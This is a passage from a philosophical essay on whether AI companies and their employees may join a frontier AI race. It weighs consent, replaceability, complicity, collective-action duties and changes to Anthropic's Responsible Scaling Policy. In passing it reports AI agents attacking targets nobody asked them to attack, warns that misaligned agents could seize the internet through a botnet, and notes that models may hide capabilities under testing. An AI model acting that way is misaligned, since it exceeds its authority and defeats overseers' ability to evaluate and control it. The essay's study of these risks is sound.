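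Winning the race might not end the loop. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late. Even an offer to slow down can arouse suspicion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

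Two racers may both claim to be acting in defence when only one of them is right, just as a burglar and a householder may both claim self-defence. But each racer is judging its own case and has a strong interest in the answer.

Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to judge fairly. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment risks are dangers from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) But the same essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but the incidents show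 that their care has not been enough. If a company's right to race depends on being safer than others, it should be able to give evidence that would persuade someone who does not already trust it. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could provide some of that evidence.

### Tools that serve attack as well as defence

The philosopher John Forge, a critic of weapons research, argues that no weapon is defensive in itself. An anti-aircraft missile can protect a city from bombers, but it can also protect an invading army from the defenders' aircraft. The missile's designer does not decide how others will use it, and the design may outlast the war and the government it was made for.

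Forge's point applies well to models that find security flaws. Such a model is not in itself defensive, because it searches the code in the same way whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Rendall and colleagues make the same observation about AI in general, which could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it. The point applies less well to the repairs a company makes with the model, which are defensive because nobody can break into a computer with one. Attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was, but this helps them only against machines whose owners have not installed the repair.

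Building AI for defence works only if defenders have a head start, and developers cannot control for long who has the technology. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) guessed that models like those used in military AI at the time would be available to almost anyone within two or three years. They describe how the defence contractor Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used an open language model from EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war.

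Choosing customers carefully also cannot prevent a model from attacking targets unasked. OpenAI's agents did this, and no criminal had bought or stolen them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A developer whose model is good at breaking into systems has to control the model as well as the people who use it.

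Trusilo and Danks also hold that developers bear some responsibility for any reasonably foreseeable use, even if they neither wanted it nor thought about it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to consider what will happen. But developers can reduce or even remove this responsibility by taking steps to make the harmful use less likely. Trusilo and Danks suggest testing by people with different points of view, watermarks hidden in a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and systems for monitoring and reporting uses in conflict.

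Trusilo and Danks wrote about civilian systems, not ones built for security, but their standard is useful here too. Anthropic clearly foresaw that attackers would want Mythos Preview, and withholding it from general release counts in the company's favour. But that precaution does nothing about similar models that rivals build in response. By their standard, Anthropic would also bear some responsibility for those models if it could foresee that it would speed up their arrival.

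### Risking other people's lives without asking

Even a company that lowered the overall risk would be acting on behalf of billions of people who had not asked it to. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks the passenger and his family whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger naturally declines.

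Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release a new model. A model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss is also greater, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. The driver, unlike Altman, also asked first. Häggström thinks these differences together give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

One way to judge such a gamble is by its *expected value*, the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström takes that figure very seriously, but does not treat it as proof that the release would be wrong. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to conclusions that nobody could live by. He notes that even crossing the street has a minute chance of setting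 off a global catastrophe.

The probabilities in the invented example are not tiny. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the extra half a percentage point of risk would mean 40 million expected deaths. But expected value also includes benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay could also lead to deaths. And if the company lowered the risk by half a percentage point, then by the same reasoning it would save 40 million expected lives, and might have a duty to join the race.

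Some people prefer to set a limit on the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2 per cent, and he argues that AI might save humanity from the many other threats to its survival. Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but he judges the present risk to be well into double digits, which he considers far too high.

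He also warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If each of 35 releases carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. This matters especially in a race, because several companies could each keep to a limit that sounded strict while their combined risk far exceeded it.

On a consent-based view, good odds alone do not justify a risk, because people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives without their consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that someone who takes undue risks can wrong others even if no harm results. If that is right, the passengers would still have a legitimate complaint after the taxi landed safely on the other side, and a good outcome would not show that an AI company had been entitled to take the risk.

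But requiring every individual's consent would, as Häggström points out, give each person on Earth a veto, and no large project could go ahead. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would take election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like this. Amodei agreed a year later that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Häggström is asking for more than this, since people could have a say in how a model is used without having had a say in whether to build it. His own proposal also leaves a problem unsolved, because American voters could authorise an American company to endanger Americans but could not consent on behalf of Brazilians or Indians.

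A defender of the company will reply that bystanders face a 10 per cent risk even if the company stays out, so joining does not take them from safety into danger. If joining lowers their risk, they would surely agree to it if they could be asked, just as an unconscious patient would agree to a life-saving operation.

This is a serious reply, and it could be enough if the company did lower the risk. But surgeons need good evidence that an operation will help, and a company has no such evidence if it does not know which side of the break-even point it is on. Surgeons also need consent unless they cannot get it in time, and AI companies could at least ask legislatures for permission before going further.

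Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. He doubts that their current tests can show this, because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

### Does the leader have a special duty?

All these objections seem to apply most strongly to whoever is ahead. The leader does most to set the pace that others try to match. It also has the weakest claim to be acting in defence, since nobody else yet has a more powerful system. Werner's concession that alarm could be reasonable applies only to a country that has fallen behind. Rendall and colleagues similarly urge the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work on safety both alone and with others.

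A company leading the race also has much to gain from being trusted to set its pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes companies' incentives, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

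A leading company still has a duty to slow down, because it can use its lead to run longer tests without being overtaken. The duty is limited, because a company that slows down too much will lose its lead, and the next company may be more reckless. A company whose purpose is to set an example can slow down further than one trying to reach superintelligence before a dangerous rival, because by Amodei's own account a company in second place can still set an example.

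But it may not be obvious who is leading. Bauschard points out that one country can have the best model while another has more robots in its factories. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two rivals could each sincerely believe they were behind, so neither would think the duty to slow down was theirs.

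## What an individual is responsible for when someone else would do the work

A worker who is certain that her company should slow down can't slow it by herself. She can refuse to work on its models, but the company will probably hire someone else, who may care less about safety. Bernard Williams (1973) invented the best-known case of this kind in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably push it along faster.

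Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, conclude that George should take the job because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams objects that this relies on *negative responsibility*, the idea that George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so that if he refuses, he is responsible for his rival's extra progress. Williams thinks that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons. Expecting him to drop it because another man has different plans is, in Williams's words, "an attack on his integrity".

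A utilitarian might call George squeamish, since he avoids doing the work himself while the world gets slightly worse. Williams answers that this treats George's reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling. George is reluctant because he judges the work to be wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

Integrity does not settle every case, however. Williams also describes Jim, a traveller who meets a captain about to have 20 prisoners shot. The captain offers to free the other 19 if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He suggests it may matter that the prisoners are real people standing in front of Jim. They are also begging him to accept, whereas nobody has asked to be endangered by an AI engineer in order to reduce a greater danger.

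Many people at AI companies also differ from George, who doesn't want to work on weapons. An engineer whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe may see a job at Anthropic as the best way to act on it. Her integrity then gives her no reason to refuse the job, though she could still be wrong about the effects of her work.

### Would it happen anyway?

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company refused. It matters because it reduces *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. If George's rival would do the same research, George makes no difference to the weapons by taking the job. The rival would in fact work faster, so George even does some good by slowing the research.

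Glover (1975) observed that most people are reluctant to take the defence "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But he thought it was very hard to refute, especially for anyone who believes that moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences.

People who use this argument often leave out some of the consequences of refusing. A replacement may take months to find and may be less able. If OpenAI fills the vacancy with an engineer from Google DeepMind, the industry as a whole may still be one engineer short. The person who refuses will also do something else with her time, which could be worth more than anything she would have done at the company.

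Refusals can also influence other people. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, explains that an act that seems to make no difference may make one through what Glover calls *spirals*. Williams thought George was too obscure to set an example. An engineer who resigns in public, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, is less obscure, and her colleagues may start to ask why they are staying.

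The Pomona notes also disagree with Glover about fairness. He distinguishes someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from someone who doesn't bother to vote, which makes no extra work for other voters. The notes argue that shirking can be unfair even if nobody else has to do more. An engineer who keeps her salary while hoping that others will give up theirs to slow AI down is open to this complaint, however little her quitting would achieve.

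### Judging an act only by its separate effect

The argument from replaceability can fail even if the person who uses it has counted every consequence correctly. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that we should consider the effects of what people do together, not only the effects of single acts. Together, the two gunmen killed a man who would otherwise have lived.

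Parfit thinks people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have produced a better result, and that anyone who could have persuaded the group to do so should have tried. George's group is larger than the laboratory's staff. If ten chemists, including George, would accept the job, it will stay unfilled only if all ten refuse. His refusal is one of the ten needed, but it achieves nothing while any of the others is willing to take the job.

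Another excuse some people give is that their contribution is too small to matter. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself.

Very small chances also matter if the stakes are high enough. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure, because a reactor has many parts and runs for many days. An AI engineer would also be wrong to ignore her work if it changed the chance of human extinction by one in a million. This gives her a reason to take her job seriously, but doesn't by itself give her a reason to refuse it, because her work might lower the chance.

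Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that many contributions that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only one purchase in every 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so on average she is responsible for one. Similarly, most new engineers may not change when a model is ready, but one may be the hire that lets the company start training a month earlier.

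Kagan's calculation works because a chicken that one customer doesn't buy may go unsold. If somebody else always bought it instead, the customer's choice would save no chickens. His argument is therefore a good answer to an engineer who says her contribution is too small to matter, but not to one who says somebody else would do the work if she didn't.

Julia Nefsky thinks that an act can help to bring something about even if it makes no difference. Nefsky (2016), *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who supports Hillary Clinton and feels that her vote makes progress towards victory, though she would admit that it won't decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right that her vote can play a real part in the result, as long as it isn't superfluous. By the same reasoning, an engineer's refusal could help to slow AI down if a slowdown might otherwise fail because too few people refused.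 Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, replies that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she gives.

### A thousand workers

When each worker considers only the effect of her own refusal, most of the harm they do together can go uncounted. Suppose that 1,000 equally productive engineers build a system that does 1,000 units of harm, and that the harm is proportional to the number of engineers at work. If one engineer refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the company finds someone just as good, so her refusal prevents 0.1 units of harm on average. The separate effects of all 1,000 engineers add up to 100 units, or a tenth of the harm. But if they all refuse and the company can't replace them, they prevent all 1,000 units.

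The sums differ because each engineer assumes in her calculation that the other 999 will stay in their jobs and that the replacements are free to take her place. Both assumptions are reasonable for one engineer, but they cannot hold for all 1,000 at once. Similarly, one puncture delays a driver with one spare tyre by 20 minutes, but four punctures at once delay her by much more than 80 minutes, because the same spare can't replace all four tyres.

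A more realistic company could replace only some of its staff. Suppose it can fill nine in ten vacancies until it has hired 180 people, after which nobody is left to hire.

| Engineers who refuse | Replacements | Harm prevented | Average per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 180 | 320 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 0.82 |

Each of the first 200 refusals prevents only a tenth of a unit of harm, while each later one prevents a full unit. How easily an engineer can be replaced therefore depends on how many of her colleagues are also refusing.

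This doesn't mean that an engineer who leaves on her own prevents a whole unit. Kagan rejects the kind of accounting that would divide the 1,000 units equally and assign one to each engineer. He borrows an example from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each were credited with saving five lives, the fifth person would be justified in joining the rescue even if she could have saved one other person instead. But her joining would save no additional lives, so she should save the other person.

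An engineer who wants to know what will happen if she alone resigns should therefore use the figure of 0.1, but she should not use it to argue that she bears only a tenth of a share of the blame. If all 1,000 engineers argued this, they would accept blame for 100 units between them, and nobody would answer for the other 900.

### Complicity

*Complicity* is responsibility for a wrong that a person knowingly contributed to or joined in, even if their own part made little difference. It can explain who is responsible for the missing 900 units.

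The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people become complicit in a harm by intentionally taking part in it. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned just the same if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds that each airman is nevertheless accountable for the destruction, because he intentionally did his part in a joint attack. By this reasoning, someone who intentionally joins a project is accountable for what it does, even if it would have succeeded without her.

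This explains why replaceable people can be to blame, but not how much. Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It grows with the badness of the wrong and with how much a person contributes to it. It also depends on whether she acts voluntarily and knows what she is contributing to. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but isn't required for it. On their view, a contribution need not turn out to be decisive, as long as it might have been.

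Lepora and Goodin apply this to the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and lived off the aid. The agencies knew they were contributing to a wrong and hated it, but they also kept large numbers of innocent people alive. Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity can sometimes be justified on balance, though a person with good reason to stay may still be answerable for their part in the wrong.

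All of this assumes that someone is doing wrong. If the argument from defence succeeds and Anthropic is entitled to build its models, its engineers aren't complicit in wrongdoing by helping. If the argument fails because the company is imposing risks on people who never agreed to them, employees can be complicit in that even if no disaster follows.

### Three people in one company

A capabilities researcher, who works on making models more powerful, bears the most responsibility if the company is doing wrong. She contributes directly to the danger, probably understands it, and aims to create the capabilities that cause it. If she hopes the model will serve defenders, her purpose is better than that of someone who only wants to win, but she contributes just as much to the danger. If she is unusually talented, she is harder to replace, which increases both her causal responsibility and her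 complicity.

A safety researcher's work may reduce the danger, as she intends, but it may also help the company sell its models and train the next ones. Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers against working at frontier companies, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. A safety researcher who knows this can't claim to be unaware of the side effect, but she can reasonably argue that the benefit outweighs it.

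An accountant at the same company doesn't work on the models and is easy to replace. He may know little about the risks, and his purpose is probably to earn a living. Kutz's principle still applies to him to some extent, since he knowingly does his part in running the company, but on Lepora and Goodin's view his complicity is slight. This has more to do with what he does than with whether his job is technical. A lobbyist who persuades legislators to drop a safety law may contribute more to the danger than most of the engineers, even though he has never worked on a model.

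### Should anyone take the job?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he took a job at a company whose technology he thinks could end human civilisation. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, mostly studying the risks of AI. He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the danger of building it. The only good reason he sees for trying is that somebody else might build it anyway.

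He joined to help decide the character and values of Anthropic's model Claude, work he thought his background especially suited him for. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is more likely than other developers to share safety research, publicise alarming results and support regulation. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he distrusts any hope that depends on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

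Carlsmith does not think his decision depends on whether Anthropic does good overall. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first guess, to make it better at doing harm. But her own work might do enough good to outweigh this. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

When engineers ask Rogero whether to work at a frontier company, he always says no. He argues that the companies' main product is research that makes AI more powerful, that none of them is on course to make it safe, and that commercial pressure pushes safety work towards whatever helps the next release. He doubts that one more researcher would change this, because a junior employee would have little influence and might never see the most important information. If she did see it, she could probably raise the alarm only once. He would rather she worked on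 policy or for an independent group that tests models.

Rogero also responds to George's argument as a careful engineer might make it, that she will advance capabilities no more than the person who would otherwise get the job, and will do more for safety. He accepts that the claim about capabilities may be true, but he would not want humanity's future to depend on his being no better at his job than the next candidate.

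Replaceability creates a difficulty for both Carlsmith and Rogero. A new safety researcher adds little danger or safety if she is easy to replace, but may add a lot of both if she isn't. For Carlsmith's argument to work, he needs to be hard to replace in shaping Claude's character without adding much to the race. That is possible, since his work isn't mainly about making models more powerful. But he concedes that his work may matter less than he hopes, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, however well written. Rogero needs to explain how companies would use good safety research from outside if they employed nobody who understood it. He could reply that ordinary engineers would follow clear instructions if outsiders had time to write them, and that researchers who join the companies shorten that time.

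Rogero's evidence supports a strong presumption against joining, but not his "always", because a rare person in an unusual job could be an exception. His case against joining is more convincing for an engineer whose work would mainly advance capabilities. Hardly any of Carlsmith's reasons for joining apply to her job.

### May a good result excuse breaking the rule?

Carlsmith leaves mostly open whether it could be wrong to take a job that does good on balance. In online arguments about Anthropic, some critics have said it could be, because there is a rule against building something that may kill everyone. They argue that other people's willingness to do wrong doesn't give you permission to do it too. If several gangs are planning to murder Bob, for example, you may not try to murder him first by a method he is slightly more likely to survive.

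Defenders of plans like Anthropic's reply that the rule must allow exceptions when the danger will exist whatever one does. Any country that keeps nuclear weapons adds to the risk of nuclear war, yet few people think that each should disarm alone. The defenders argue that a company that can lower the chance of catastrophe, after allowing for its own biases, should be free to do so even if its work creates some new risks.

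The critics' best answer is that rules like this exist because people are bad at judging when to break them. Every company in the race can claim an exception meant for anyone who sincerely expects to lower the risk. But critics could allow a narrower exception, such as one for a company that loudly announces that its product might kill everyone, asks the public to shut down its whole industry, and lobbies seriously for that. Outsiders can check whether a company has done these things, but they can't easily check its estimate of its own good influence.

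Anthropic does not meet this standard. Amodei has asked for laws that would slow the industry down, but he rejects a full stop. Carlsmith comes closer as an individual, because in the essay announcing his new job he supported a worldwide halt to building superintelligence until people know far more about how to do it safely. He does not think Anthropic must stop alone in the meantime, since some of its competitors seem determined to continue regardless.

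### Distrusting one's own verdict

People deciding whether to work at an AI company often have a lot to gain from taking the job. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader said that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith may earn a different amount. Another reader asked why he was willing to accept shares in the company, since he might one day have to advise it to do something that would lower their value.

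Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real but that he would accept the shares for now. He wanted to give money away, but he also mentioned his own security and freedom and the possibility of having children. He planned to live in a way that would let him leave Anthropic comfortably, and to reconsider the shares as he learned more. Another Anthropic employee wrote that he hardly ever noticed his shares affecting his judgement, and had made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed this was a risk, but thought his friends, status and wish not to hurt anyone's feelings biased him more than the money did.

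These biases needn't be large to change the answer. Suppose an engineer estimates that her work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 units and that speeding up the company would raise it by 2. If wanting the job has led her to overstate the benefit by a quarter and understate the harm by a fifth, the true figures are 2.4 and 2.5, and she would do slightly more harm than good. If she had estimated the benefit at 10 units, the true figure would be 8, still well above the harm. She should therefore trust her estimate much less when it only narrowly favours taking the job.

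People on Rogero's side who have built a career on criticising AI companies also have friends and a reputation to lose if they change their minds. But they do not usually stand to lose very valuable shares, so the discount should normally be larger for those who take the job.

An engineer can partly protect herself by consulting people who gain nothing from her choice, and by writing down before she starts what would make her leave. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, left in 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Carlsmith has said that he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and that Anthropic itself might one day have to drop out of the race. Readers asked what would make dropping out the right decision, and that kind of condition is hardest to set once a person is already being paid.

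George is in much the same position. Williams's readers can take it as given that a keener man is waiting for the job, but a real George would have only the word of the older chemist, who wants him to accept. His poor health, tired wife and small children would also give George a strong motive to believe him.

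## What each party owes when only a joint stop would work

George can't keep the weapons job unfilled unless the other nine chemists refuse it too, so he has to decide what to do in the meantime. An AI company that wants the whole industry to slow down is in much the same position, and so is an engineer who wants her whole company to slow down.

### Cutting back alone

In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), Baylor Johnson considers people who share a resource, such as a pasture, and will ruin it if they all use as much as they like. A herder who takes some of her cattle away doesn't save the pasture, because the other herders' animals can eat the grass hers would have eaten. Johnson concludes that her duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone, and that she has no duty to cut back alone.

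Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) reaches a similar view about climate change in *It's Not My Fault*. He asks whether it is wrong to drive a wasteful car just for fun. He tries one moral principle after another and finds none that gives a convincing reason to condemn the drive, which he compares to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood. He argues that the driver should work to get the government to act, even if that means a law against such drives.

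Marion Hourdequin (2010) replies in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* that people with integrity try to make their private conduct fit their public commitments, so someone who campaigns for limits on emissions should also cut her own. Hourdequin adds that people learn how to behave from those around them, so cutting back can help persuade others to join. She uses integrity to ask more of people who already want a joint solution, whereas Williams used it to defend George's refusal.

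Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about individual drivers fits an engineer better than a company. There are more than a billion drivers but only a handful of frontier developers, and one developer's model might cause a catastrophe by itself, so a company can't claim that its contribution is negligible. It can still use Johnson's argument that others would take whatever it gave up, but it needs evidence that its rivals would do so.

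Johnson's view also gives the herder a duty to speak to her neighbours about a limit, even though she is free to keep all her cattle.

### Who is to blame if nobody organises?

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, Virginia Held (1970) imagines strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attack, and they obviously should. Held thinks we can blame them as a group for doing nothing. In another of her cases, three passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building. They could free him but disagree about how, and he dies. Held thinks they may be to blame for failing to organise themselves to choose a method, though not for failing to carry out any particular one.

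The leading AI developers are more like the passers-by. Even those whose senior figures backed a slower pace in September would have to choose a method. They could limit computing power, wait longer between models or adopt a common safety standard, and each method would suit some companies better than others. By Held's reasoning, they could be to blame for having no way to choose if they could have created one. If competition law is an obstacle, they can at least ask a government to change the law or to bring them together.

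In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that a group can have duties only if it has a way of making decisions. Where no such group exists, each person may have a duty to take steps towards forming one, and the new group then has the duty to act. In *Group Duties* (2019), she argues that once a group has a duty, its members must use their roles to help it fulfil that duty. For example, an Anthropic lawyer who thinks the company should seek a joint slowdown can draft terms for one, which a machine-learning engineer probably can't.

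In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Anne Schwenkenbecher asks more of people who have not organised than Collins does. She argues that they can hold a duty jointly if they can see what they could do together, and that each then has a duty to contribute. OpenAI's first duty, on Collins's view, might be to propose a body that could set a limit. Schwenkenbecher's view could already require OpenAI to do its share of an obvious first step, such as delaying its next training run, if it had good reason to expect the others to do the same. The statements of September gave each company more reason to expect this, though actual delays would be stronger evidence.

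### Disarming alone and disarming together

Philosophers argued about the same choice when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Douglas Lackey (1982), in *Missiles and Morals*, compared three policies for the United States: seeking nuclear superiority, keeping enough weapons to retaliate, and giving them up even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Judging by expected deaths, he favoured giving them up. A disarmed country might suffer a nuclear attack, but an all-out nuclear war requires two armed sides and would kill far more people. If, for illustration, a one-sided attack would kill a tenth as many, disarming alone would reduce expected deaths unless it made an attack more than ten times as likely.

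Russell Hardin's reply, *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament* (1983), added mutual disarmament to the comparison. This would remove both arsenals, but each side would have to trust the other or inspect it, and a country that secretly kept a few bombs would have enormous power over one that had none. Disarming alone requires no inspectors, but it leaves the other arsenal in place. Even someone who accepts Lackey's figures therefore has to ask whether disarming alone would make the other country more likely to follow, or would remove its reason to negotiate.

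Lackey's argument is weaker for AI. If the United States had given up its nuclear weapons, it and the Soviet Union could not have fought an all-out nuclear war. A company that stops building AI removes one source of danger, but the worst outcome remains possible because several other companies could each still lose control of a model.

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the Catholic bishops of the United States accepted nuclear deterrence, but only on strict conditions and as a step towards disarmament. They did not ask their country to disarm alone. The weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, and the country could keep enough to deter an attack but must not seek superiority. The bishops wanted the government to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. They also supported limited first steps by the United States, for a set period, in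 the hope that the Soviet Union would match them.

An AI company could defend itself in the same way by saying it builds frontier models only until everyone can stop or slow down together. It would then have to accept similar limits. It could keep up with its rivals, but it would need a special reason to move further ahead, and it would have to consider whether releasing each new model would make a joint slowdown harder. Amodei's reason for wanting a lead is that democracies could use it to work on safety, and the bishops' conditions would require him to actually use it that way.

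### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic works out what it owes alone and what it can ask of everyone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It tied sets of safeguards to levels of capability, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures that were just as protective. If those failed, it would withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

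Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of these levels without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the American government to regulate them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment to pause. The company cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an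 Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

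Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarises three of the policy's levels.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | Make a strong case that users and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
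| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against most states |
| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Research better security, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports that outsiders review | Show that state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

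Anthropic takes a position similar to Johnson's. It does not accept a duty to meet the industry-wide standard alone, but says it will promote that standard by setting an example, solving technical problems and arguing for new policies.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a good argument against promising to stop alone for years, but a weaker one against short delays. A company that paused for two months would not usually lose its place at the frontier, and its researchers could keep studying the models it already had. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause for as long as the safeguards took and kept a promise to pause for a limited time.

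### When Anthropic would still stop

An appendix to version 3.4 contains two commitments to delay, both about what Anthropic calls *highly capable* models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the speed of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection.

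Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. The second lapses if even one relevant competitor lacks good safeguards. Both also require strong evidence before Anthropic has to hold back, so neither clearly applies if the company is unsure how its rivals are doing.

In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, and the company now says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. Version 3.4 narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down by as much, Anthropic will not count this as the doubling that its definition requires.

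*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Neither commitment required this pause. The appendix therefore sets a minimum, and Anthropic may do more. But rivals can plan around a commitment more easily than around a decision that the company might reverse next month.

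### The case for the change

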